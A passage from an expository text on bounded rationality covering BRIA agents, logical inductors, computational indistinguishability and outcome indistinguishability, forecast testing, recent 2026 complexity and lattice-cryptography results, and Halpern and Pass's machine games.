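A BRIA also avoids the contradiction in the adversarial offer, the earlier choice between 1/2 for certain and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's own program picks the certain 1/2. The hypothesis "take the certain 1/2, and promise 1/2" always delivers the promised amount, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average. Because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the certain 1/2 in nearly every round. It also has to test the hypothesis "take the other option,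 and promise 1", but each test earns nothing and lowers that hypothesis's record by 1, so the tests can become increasingly rare. If the agent runs them only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs ten in the first 1,000 rounds and earns 495 instead of 500. The agent avoids the contradiction because it never has to work out what the option it rejects would have paid.

### An auction between hypotheses

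Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by having the hypotheses bid for control of the agent. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole account if that is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate.
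3. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money until it can no longer afford to win. If its promises keep exceeding the agent's estimates, it must have spent its allowance on failed tests, so its record falls without limit and the agent covers it. No account goes below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can never exceed the sum of all allowances. The construction works if the allowances are small enough to become negligible per round, but large enough for each hypothesis to receive an unlimited amount over time.

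One suitable allowance gives hypothesis number i the amount 1/(t × i²) in round t. After a million rounds, the allowances total less than 24, so the agent has overestimated its rewards by less than 0.000024 per round on average. But this allowance makes learning extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis always earns 0.6 and the tenth could earn 0.8. The tenth hypothesis cannot outbid the first until its account exceeds 0.6, which takes more than 10²⁵ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) shortens the wait to about a thousand rounds, but the agent might then overestimate by up to 0.0033 per round on average over the first million rounds.

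### Why the agent must compute more than its critics

A BRIA needs more computation than any of the hypotheses it covers. Suppose the comparison class contains every hypothesis whose running time in round t is O(g(t)), meaning at most a constant multiple of g(t) steps. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent with running time O(g(t)) can cover this whole class, as long as the agent keeps facing real choices with an estimate below 1.

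If such an agent existed, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent will not take, and promise a reward of 1. This takes only O(g(t)) steps, so the hypothesis would belong to the class. It would repeatedly promise more than the agent's estimate, but the agent could never test it, because a test requires taking the recommended option.

However, the agent needs only slightly more time, since O(g(t) × q(t)) steps are enough for a function q that grows without limit as slowly as one likes. The agent starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds more, and q(t) covers the growing work of running them all. The more slowly q grows, the more slowly the agent can add hypotheses. An agent that adds its kth hypothesis in round 2^(2^k) will have considered only four after a billion rounds.

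### Regret and randomization

Computer scientists usually judge an agent that learns from a set of expert strategies by its regret, which is what the best expert would have earned minus what the agent earned. A learner is good if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. This standard counts the rewards of options that the agent did not take.

No deterministic agent can meet this standard in the adversarial offer. If it takes the certain 1/2, the other option would have paid 1. If it takes the other option, it gets 0 when it could have had 1/2. Either way, its regret is 1/2 in every round. An agent can avoid regret by choosing at random, provided the prediction cannot depend on its coin tosses. If it takes the certain option half the time, the other option is also worth 1/2 on average, so neither option is better.

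Oesterheld and colleagues concede that programs can almost always randomize in practice. To predict such a program's choice, an opponent would need its source code and the exact state of the machine and of any random input. But Oesterheld and colleagues object to a theory of rational choice that works only if the agent has random numbers the environment cannot predict.

They also give a case in which minimizing regret means earning less. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A is worth 0.25 + p/2, and option B is always worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have been worth 1. An agent that always takes B earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because it would have earned the same from A. A BRIA learns to take A, because following the hypothesis "take A, and promise 0.75" always earns the promised amount.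 This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a long-standing philosophical dispute over whether to choose the option that a predictor rewards people for choosing. People who would take B in such cases will not accept the example as an objection to minimizing regret.

Ignoring the rewards of unchosen options also has a drawback. The environment that Lattimore and Hutter used against computable agents rewards only the actions the agent does not take, so a deterministic BRIA would never earn anything in it. The agent would still satisfy the BRIA criterion, because every hypothesis it tested would also earn nothing.

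### Two such agents in a game

If two BRIAs play the same game against each other repeatedly, each one's long-run average payoff is at least its maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee by always taking the same action. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a kind of folk theorem, a result that many outcomes of a repeated game are stable. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to that pattern or to one as close to it as desired.

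Some pairs of BRIAs cooperate in almost every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. This is possible because 0.7 exceeds the maximin payoff of 0.3. In the construction, each player always estimates its payoff at 0.5, and both cooperate except in rare rounds set aside for testing hypotheses. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 1, a player tests it only in rounds when the other player defects, so each test earns 0.3 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.7. Agents that minimize regret end up defecting, because they count what they would have earned by defecting against a cooperator.

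The cooperation depends on the two players coordinating their tests, which is a lot to assume of agents built separately. Concern for the future plays no part, since BRIAs consider only the current round. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this standard of rationality, but it does not imply that any two BRIAs will cooperate, since other pairs defect almost all the time.

The guaranteed payoff can also be zero. In matching pennies with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a player who always shows the same side is guaranteed nothing. An opponent with enough computation to run a BRIA's program could therefore beat the BRIA every time.

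### Guarantees only in the long run

Both standards concern infinite sequences, so neither rules out any choice in a single decision, such as a bet on one digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on day 23. The same is true for any finite number of days. A BRIA can likewise make absurd choices for its first million rounds.

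Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to calculate how long a logical inductor takes to become reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. Two searches run side by side could then determine whether any given sentence is provable. The first looks for a proof and succeeds if the sentence is provable. The second looks for a margin ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. It succeeds if the sentence is not provable, because the price then converges to a value below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so the supposed program cannot exist.

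BRIAs are also myopic, because each hypothesis promises a reward only for the current round. Suppose that in each round an agent can take 0.5, or take 0.4 and add 0.4 to both options in the next round. An agent that always takes the smaller amount earns 0.8 per round from the second round on. A BRIA learns to take the larger amount in nearly every round and earns about 0.5 per round, because the hypothesis that recommends the larger amount always achieves the reward it promises.

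A logical inductor does not choose what to think about either. It could in principle supply the probabilities needed to calculate the value of computation, but finding its prices would usually take far more computation than working out the facts directly.

### Arbitrage against language models

A more practical test uses a few simple bettors and the forecasts an agent makes at one moment. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats a language model's probabilities as prices and calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. The bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that calculates its payments with a fixed formula. With the paper's settings, a bettor who moves the price of an event from q to p wins ln(p/q) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it does not, where a negative number is a loss.

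For example, a model might give probability q to an event and r to the event not happening. The two should add up to 1. If they do not, the bettor can trade on both questions and be sure of winning

−2 × ln( √(q(1 − r)) + √((1 − q)r) ) dollars.

The model fails the check if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent. Probabilities of 60% and 50% fail narrowly, with a profit of 1.02 cents. Errors allow more profit when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 50% and 54% are 4 points too high in total and pass because they allow a profit of only 0.16 cents, while 1% and 95% are 4 points too low in total and fail because they allow 1.6 cents.

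This test works on forecasts of events that have not happened yet, because the profit does not depend on the outcome. But the bettors profit only from contradictions between forecasts, so a model could pass by answering 50% to every question. A logical inductor must also withstand traders who have found a pattern that helps them predict which claims will turn out to be true.

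## When does passing every efficient test count as being right?

A logical inductor only has to withstand efficient bettors. Similarly, cryptographers accept an imitation, such as a program's substitute for coin tosses, if no efficient test can distinguish it from the original, even if the two are very different. Predictions meet the same standard if no efficient test can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities.

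### Computational indistinguishability

A test D is a program that reads a sample and outputs "yes" or "no". Its advantage in telling source X from source Y is

| Pr[D(X) = yes] − Pr[D(Y) = yes] |.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as the size n of each sample grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. An advantage of 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n is not, because someone who runs the test on about n² samples can work out which source produced them.

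A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses. Its output is far from uniformly random. For example, a generator that turns 256 bits into 512 can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² possible strings. A test that tries every seed could tell the generator's output from coin tosses almost without error, but it might have to run the generator 2²⁵⁶ times.

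In 1986, Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published a generator that repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by N, and outputs the remainder's last binary digit. N is the product of two secret primes. If N is 77 and the starting number is 4, the remainders are 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the output is 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats. When N has several hundred digits, the output normally doesn't repeat in any practical amount of time. Anyone who could efficiently tell the output from coin tosses could factor N efficiently.

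This is a proof by reduction, which shows how to turn a successful test into a solution to a problem researchers believe is hard. It relies on the hardness assumption that no efficient algorithm factors such numbers.

### The hybrid argument

One step in many of these proofs turns a test of a whole string into a predictor of a single bit. Suppose a test outputs "yes" for 60% of a generator's ten-bit strings and for 50% of strings of ten coin tosses. We can define eleven sources, numbered 0 to 10, where source i takes its first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. Source 0 is then all coin tosses, and source 10 is the generator. The rate of "yes" rises by 10 percentage points over the ten steps from source 0 to source 10, so it must rise by at least 1 point at some step, from source i − 1 to source i. These two sources differ only in where bit i comes from.

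A predictor can use this difference to guess bit i from the bits before it. It fills in bit i and all later bits by tossing coins, then runs the test. If the test outputs "yes", the predictor guesses the value it tossed for bit i, and otherwise it guesses the opposite. This guess is right at least 51% of the time. Andrew Yao proved the general theorem in 1982, showing that if no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, no efficient test can distinguish the string from coin tosses.

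### What indistinguishability means for decisions

Suppose an efficient agent receives a sample, makes a choice and gets a payoff between 0 and 1. If the payoff is also efficient to compute, an efficient test can run the agent on the sample, compute the payoff u, and output "yes" with probability u. The overall probability of "yes" is then the agent's expected payoff. If two sources are computationally indistinguishable, this probability is almost the same for both, so no efficient agent does noticeably better or worse when one source replaces the other.

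This gives a version of the bet on π that does not depend on whether the digits of π are predictable. Suppose the agent can either bet on successive bits of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator or take a guaranteed 0.6 each time. If factoring is hard, no efficient strategy can earn noticeably more from these bets than from bets on coin tosses, so the agent should take the 0.6. An agent that assigns each bit a probability of 0.5 may be wrong about where the bits come from, but that error does not noticeably reduce its earnings.

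The condition that payoffs be efficiently computable matters even when the agent is efficient. Suppose a judge with unlimited computation pays 1 for any string that the generator could have produced. An efficient agent that hands over the string it received would earn 1 when the string comes from the generator and almost nothing when it comes from coin tosses.

### Predictions that no efficient test can refute

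It is hard to say what makes a prediction about one person correct. A patient given a 70% chance of surviving for five years either survives or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the five years. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose judging a predictor by the outcomes it would generate. For each patient i, one draws a simulated outcome with the predicted probability. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if every test A in the class has

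| Pr[A(i, real outcome) = yes] − Pr[A(i, simulated outcome) = yes] | ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient program can tell the two groups apart better than chance. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes every efficient test. It is wrong about every patient by 50 percentage points, yet Dwork and colleagues describe it as the best computationally feasible understanding of the situation. If someone found a fast enough way to tell the groups apart using the same medical records, the predictor would fail a test that used that method.

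The tests can have more or less access to the predictor. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a medical board audits a program that predicts survival, and may be able to see

1. only the patients' records and their real or simulated outcomes,
2. the program's prediction for each of these patients as well,
3. its predictions for any other patients the board chooses to ask about, or
4. the program's full code.

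The two lower levels of access correspond closely to standards from research on algorithmic fairness. Suppose half the patients smoke, 40% of smokers and 80% of nonsmokers survive, and a program predicts 60% for everyone. The overall average is right, but a test that outputs "yes" for smokers who survived will do so on 20% of real records and 30% of simulated ones. Multiaccuracy, one of these standards, rules out such errors by requiring the average prediction to be about right within every group in some collection.

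A program can be multiaccurate and still misleading. It might predict a 20% chance of survival for half of the smokers and 60% for the other half, even though 40% of each half survive. The average prediction for smokers is right, so the same test finds no difference. A board that sees the predictions can look for smokers who survived despite a prediction of 20%. Such smokers make up 10% of the real records but 5% of the simulated ones. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring that, within each group, about 20% of the people given a 20% chance survive, and likewise for every other prediction. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration and indistinguishability at the second level imply each other, for closely related groups and tests.

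### Why the predictor costs more than its tests

How complicated does a predictor have to be to pass? The answer does not depend on how complicated the world is. In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a regularity lemma for any function g that gives each individual a true probability, however hard g is to compute. For any class of tests f with values between −1 and 1, there is a fairly simple predictor h such that

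| E[ f(x) × (g(x) − h(x)) ] | ≤ ε

for every test in the class. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) points out that this condition is exactly multiaccuracy.

One way to prove the lemma is to start with a predictor that gives everyone 1/2 and correct it repeatedly. Whenever the average error on some test f exceeds ε, we add ε × f(x) to the prediction, or subtract it if the error has the opposite sign. Each correction lowers the average squared error, E[(g − h)²], by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε². The squared error starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 100 when ε = 0.05.

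Computing the final prediction may require running the test from each correction, so the predictor can be about 100 times as large as the tests it passes. Dwork and colleagues likewise show that, at the two lower levels of access, a circuit of size O(s/ε²) is enough if the tests are logical circuits of size s. If each test can make q queries to the predictor about other patients, the bound grows to s × q^(O(1/ε²)). With ten queries and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁰⁰ times s, even if the constant in the exponent is only 1. Under plausible complexity assumptions, no construction at the two upper levels can keep the predictor's size polynomial in both s and 1/ε. Dwork and colleagues cite this gap between the levels as a scientific reason to let auditors query risk-prediction programs, such as those used by courts, instead of only giving them past predictions.

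The agents in the previous section also need more computation than their critics, but pseudorandom generators do not. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator needs roughly n² steps per bit for an n-digit modulus, yet if factoring is hard, it passes tests that take n¹⁰⁰ steps. It can do this because its seed is secret, and knowing the generator's code does not help a test much if there are too many seeds to try. A predictor lacks this protection when the true probabilities are feasible to compute, because a test large enough to compute them can detect any predictor that gets them wrong.

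However, some predictors can pass tests larger than themselves without a hardness assumption. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) calls them supersimulators. The construction makes the same kind of corrections, but the class of tests grows with the predictor. The number of corrections is still limited in the same way, since the squared error cannot fall below zero. But if the tests can be twice as large as the current predictor, each correction can triple the predictor's size, and 100 corrections could multiply it by 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

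### Next-token prediction

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use a similar argument to explain why language models can write coherent passages even though they are trained to predict only one token at a time. Each test takes the text so far and the next k tokens, which come from either a real document or the model. A test could, for example, check grammar or verify a calculation.

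A test with advantage α can be used to improve the model by making it less likely to produce continuations that the test associates with the model rather than with real text. Cao and Vempala prove that this lowers the model's average prediction loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the improvement is 0.00025. If making a model slightly larger cannot lower its loss by this much, the model must already pass every test of the relevant size. Their procedure doesn't require knowing the tests. It trains a model, then a slightly larger one, and keeps the smaller model if the loss fell by less than this threshold. With probability at least 0.9, it needs to try only two sizes.

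The theorem is about recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size. The model also has to be much larger than the tests. For tests of size ℓ, the bound on the model's size is proportional to (k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k). With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, k²/ε⁴ is a million. The bound on the model's running time is exponential in k.

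No polynomial bound on the running time is possible if factoring is hard. Cao and Vempala consider documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily write such documents by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a language model has to write the product before the factors, so when a prompt gives the number, the model has to factor it. A small test can expose the model's mistakes by multiplying its factors and comparing the result with the number.

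*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an observer with limited time can learn from data. The observer looks for a program that runs within a time limit T and minimizes the sum of the program's length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and measures the structure the observer can find. Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits in the encoded data, which the observer cannot predict.

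Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any longer one. The same is true of a million bits from a good pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed and describe the output in little more than 256 bits, while an efficient observer needs about a million, and each description is correct for that observer's budget.

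### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass?

A weather forecaster who gives the true probability of rain each day should pass any reasonable test. In 2003, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass too. His proof covers tests that run for a fixed number of days and are very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are.

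The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew Nature's random strategy, it could probably pass by forecasting the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one player wins what the other loses, then implies that the forecaster has a single random strategy that will probably pass whatever strategy Nature uses. A forecaster can use this strategy without knowing or learning anything about the weather.

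The theorem does not limit how much computation the strategy takes. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a linear-time test that an ignorant forecaster can reliably pass only by solving computationally hard problems.

Factoring illustrates how such a test works. If each rainy day is a 1 and each dry day a 0, the first 2,000 days might spell out the product of two large primes, and the next 1,000 days the smaller prime. A forecaster fails the test only if this happens and they had given those 1,000 days a probability below 1%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because they fail only when something with a true probability below 1% happens. A forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities could pass in any weather only by giving the smaller prime a probability of at least 1%. Anyone could then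 factor such a product by presenting it to the forecaster as past weather, using the forecasts to simulate the next 1,000 days a few hundred times, and checking whether any result divides it.

An ignorant forecaster can sometimes pass even when its computation is limited. Kai-Min Chung, Edward Lui and Rafael Pass proved in *Can Theories Be Tested?* (2013) that if Nature is itself a polynomial-time program, an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that a well-informed forecaster passes. The factoring example is consistent with this result because even someone who knows exactly how Nature chooses the primes would have to factor the number to predict the weather. An efficient test can therefore distinguish an informed forecaster from an ignorant one only if the right forecasts are hard to compute, or if the test does more than compare forecasts with the weather.

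### What happens when a hardness assumption weakens?

If P = NP, there are no pseudorandom generators, because a program could efficiently determine whether any seed produces a given string. Proving without any assumption that a generator is secure would therefore prove P ≠ NP, and whether P ≠ NP is still an open question. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. Researchers had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

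Other assumptions have turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The exponential time hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI disproved this in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. The algorithm is still far from polynomial, so it does not settle whether P = NP. Many other lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true.

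The refutation has no direct practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

A month later, Anthropic published results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with many dimensions. Lattice cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers, which could factor large numbers quickly. Much of it relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Cryptographers usually assume that these answers are computationally indistinguishable from random numbers. Many systems save time and space by using structured lattices, in which the equations follow an algebraic pattern.

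The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the results in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems, including some versions of LWE. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, taking n^(O(log n)) steps, where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, but raises 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. But quasi-polynomial time is still more than polynomial, so the algorithm does not refute the assumption that no efficient quantum program solves these problems.

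The attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards that use structured lattices. CIRG found that even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. These standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the improvement for growing n does not directly apply to them. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026), which issues the standards, assessed the results and remains confident in the standards.

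Confidence in structured lattices had already weakened. In a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein discussed a 2012 proof of "very strong hardness guarantees" for a structured version of LWE. The proof assumes that certain problems on ideal lattices, a highly structured kind, are hard. Bernstein argues that attacks have since damaged ideal lattices so badly that no expert would now recommend relying on them. The proof is still valid, but it can lose its value as evidence of security even if nobody has broken the system.

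Hardness assumptions behind older systems are also in doubt. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

CIRG encourages combining systems that rely on different mathematical problems. The same precaution works for pseudorandom generators. If we run two generators with independent seeds and output 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match, the result is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses as long as at least one generator is secure.

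## What is an equilibrium when computation has a price?

The ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium ignores the work of carrying out a strategy, so two players can be in equilibrium even if one of them has to factor a thousand-digit number before every move. Neyman's theorem on the Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for this work by limiting the programs that players can use. Another approach lets players use more complicated programs but reduces their payoffs for the extra computation.

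### Machine games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a general framework called machine games. Each player chooses a program from a set ℳ of allowed programs. The program, which can toss coins, receives the player's private information, such as a hand of cards, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns each run of the program a number, which can represent running time, memory, program length, the use of random numbers, or the effort of switching from a familiar program to a new one.

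A player's utility depends on everyone's private information, actions and complexity, so it can matter whether a player finishes before an opponent. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of the quiz show Jeopardy, where a player who thinks longer before pressing the buzzer is more likely to be right but may let someone else answer first.

Let Uᵢ be player i's expected utility, averaged over the private information and the coin tosses. A set of programs M₁, …, Mₘ, one for each player, is a computational Nash equilibrium if

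Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(M′ᵢ, M₋ᵢ) for every player i and every program M′ᵢ in ℳ,

where M₋ᵢ stands for the other players' programs. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching. With only one player, the definition requires the program with the highest expected utility after costs, which is close to bounded optimality.

### The primality game

Halpern and Pass begin with a one-player game. The player sees a random odd number and either says whether it is prime or gives up. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If computation has a price, giving up may be better.

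In one version, the numbers lie between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. Printing a fixed answer is free, but any program that runs for long enough to test a number pays a penalty of 2. The player has three sensible options:

- Testing the number earns 2 − 2 = 0.
- Always answering "composite" is wrong for about 2.9% of these numbers, so it loses about 27 on average.
- Giving up earns 1.

Giving up is therefore the only equilibrium, even though a program that just prints "prime" would earn 2 if the number is prime. In an ordinary game, an equilibrium strategy is also a best response for each piece of private information the player might receive. That isn't true here, because a program that gave the right answer for every number would have to do the test. The bet on π raised the same problem, since for any single digit, some one-step program gives the right answer.

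The penalty in this example is artificial, because real computers test numbers of this size almost instantly. Giving up is not the best choice for very large numbers either, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Once fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, at about 2,900 binary digits, a blind guess of "composite" earns more than $1 on average.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

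In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 in a draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Now suppose randomizing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, perhaps because people find it difficult, while always playing the same move does not.

A random strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its possible moves. At least one of those moves does as well as the average, and playing it every time avoids the 0.01 penalty for randomizing. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But no pair of fixed moves is stable either. If one player always plays rock, the other switches to paper, then the first switches to scissors, and so on. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

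The same thing can happen when coin tosses are free. Suppose players can compute for 10,000 steps at no charge and pay for any further steps. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can only produce probabilities of the form m/2ᵀ, where m is an integer, so it cannot produce 1/3. The player could toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This gives each move the same probability, but the number of tosses it might take has no limit.

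The lack of an exact equilibrium matters little in practice. When randomizing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, two players who both randomize perfectly are in a 0.01-equilibrium, because neither could gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies. In the other version, a player can toss the coin at most 10,000 times and play rock if every toss is tails. An opponent who always plays paper would gain less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ per game from this flaw.

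### Conditions that restore existence

Halpern and Pass proved that a machine game has an equilibrium if players can randomize between programs for free, provided that

- players choose among finitely many deterministic programs,
- there are finitely many possible pieces of private information, and
- a program can compute all the probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy.

Running the chosen program can still reduce a player's payoff. The proof treats each program as a single move in an ordinary game and includes this reduction in the payoffs. The game is finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which players randomize between programs. However, the equilibrium might require probabilities that no program can compute. To show that at least one equilibrium avoids this problem, Halpern and Pass describe the equilibria by a finite list of polynomial inequalities with computable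 coefficients. A theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg implies that such a list has a solution in computable numbers if it has any solution.

A player can then pick a program by tossing a coin to produce the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors, the player chooses rock if the number is below 1/3, scissors if it is above 2/3, and paper otherwise. Two tosses are enough half the time, but no fixed number is always enough, so the theorem requires that even very long runs of tosses be free. Halpern and Pass mention another interpretation, due to the economist Robert Aumann, in which each player uses one deterministic program and the probabilities describe what the other players expect that program to be.

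The revelation principle, a standard result about games with a trusted mediator, can also fail when computation affects payoffs. It states that if players can achieve an outcome in equilibrium through a mediator, they can also achieve it in an equilibrium where they truthfully tell a mediator all their private information. Suppose two players each hold a 1,000-bit number, and the numbers are either identical or match in at most ten places. The players earn 1 if they correctly guess whether the numbers are identical, but only if they send fewer than 12 bits. Sending the first 11 bits is enough, since two different numbers must differ in at least one of them. Players who report the whole number lose the reward, so reporting everything truthfully is not an equilibrium with any mediator.

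### A small price for memory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, players defect in every round if computation doesn't reduce their payoffs. Halpern and Pass show that subtracting a small amount from players' payoffs for using memory can make cooperation stable. In each round of their version, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δᵐ, where δ is between 0.5 and 1.

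Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. Each player sees that move at the start of the round, so a program needs no memory to play tit for tat. The best response to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which adds 2δᴺ to the total payoff in a game of N rounds. But this requires keeping track of the round number. If using any memory reduces the player's payoff by at least 2δᴺ, there is no net gain from defecting in the last round.

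The necessary charge falls quickly as the game gets longer. With δ = 0.9, it is about 0.70 for 10 rounds and 0.00005 for 100 rounds. A player who defects before the last round gains 2 in that round but loses at least 6 in the next, because the opponent then defects too. Programs that defect at random also do worse, because a program without memory cannot save its defections for the last round. Halpern and Pass conclude that both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever the game has more than two rounds and the charge is high enough.

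Charging only one player for computation is also enough. That player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

### Players as finite automata

Earlier researchers modeled players as finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, a move assigned to each, and a rule for changing state in response to the opponent's move. The number of states measures how complicated the strategy is.

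In an N-round prisoners' dilemma, an automaton needs N states to cooperate until the last round and then defect, because it has to be in a different state in every round to recognize the last one. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players have at least two states but fewer than N, as Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) also covers much larger automata. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, for any fixed k and a long enough game, if both automata have between N^(1/k) and Nᵏ states, some equilibrium gives each player more than 3 − 1/k per round, where full cooperation gives 3. With k = 10, each player averages more than 2.9.

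Automata of this size could easily count the rounds, so the players have to fill each other's memory. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) describes Neyman's players as starting with a long "password to heaven" that uses up their states. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis used a similar method in 1994. As Yue and Mengrui explain in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, each player makes the other memorize something at the start. They cooperate for a while, then prove to each other that they still remember it, and they defect forever after any deviation.

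*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes this approach for getting cooperation by "exhausting" the machine. Halpern and Pass also doubt that it explains why people cooperate, because the strategies are so complicated. Tit for tat in a game where using memory lowers a player's payoff is a more believable explanation.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also found that if both automata can have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states in a game of n rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that cooperation is possible in long games even if only one automaton's limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, as long as both automata can have at least as many states as there are rounds.

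These results limit the number of states but don't penalize additional states within the limit. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) adds a penalty for every state a player keeps. The game is repeated forever, and the penalty is so small that players first maximize their average payoff and then minimize their number of states. Without the penalty, players can easily sustain cooperation, for example by each cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. With the penalty, this is no longer an equilibrium. Neither player uses the punishment state while both cooperate, so each does better by deleting it, and the other can then defect without being punished. Tit for tat fails for the same reason, because it needs a second state for defecting.

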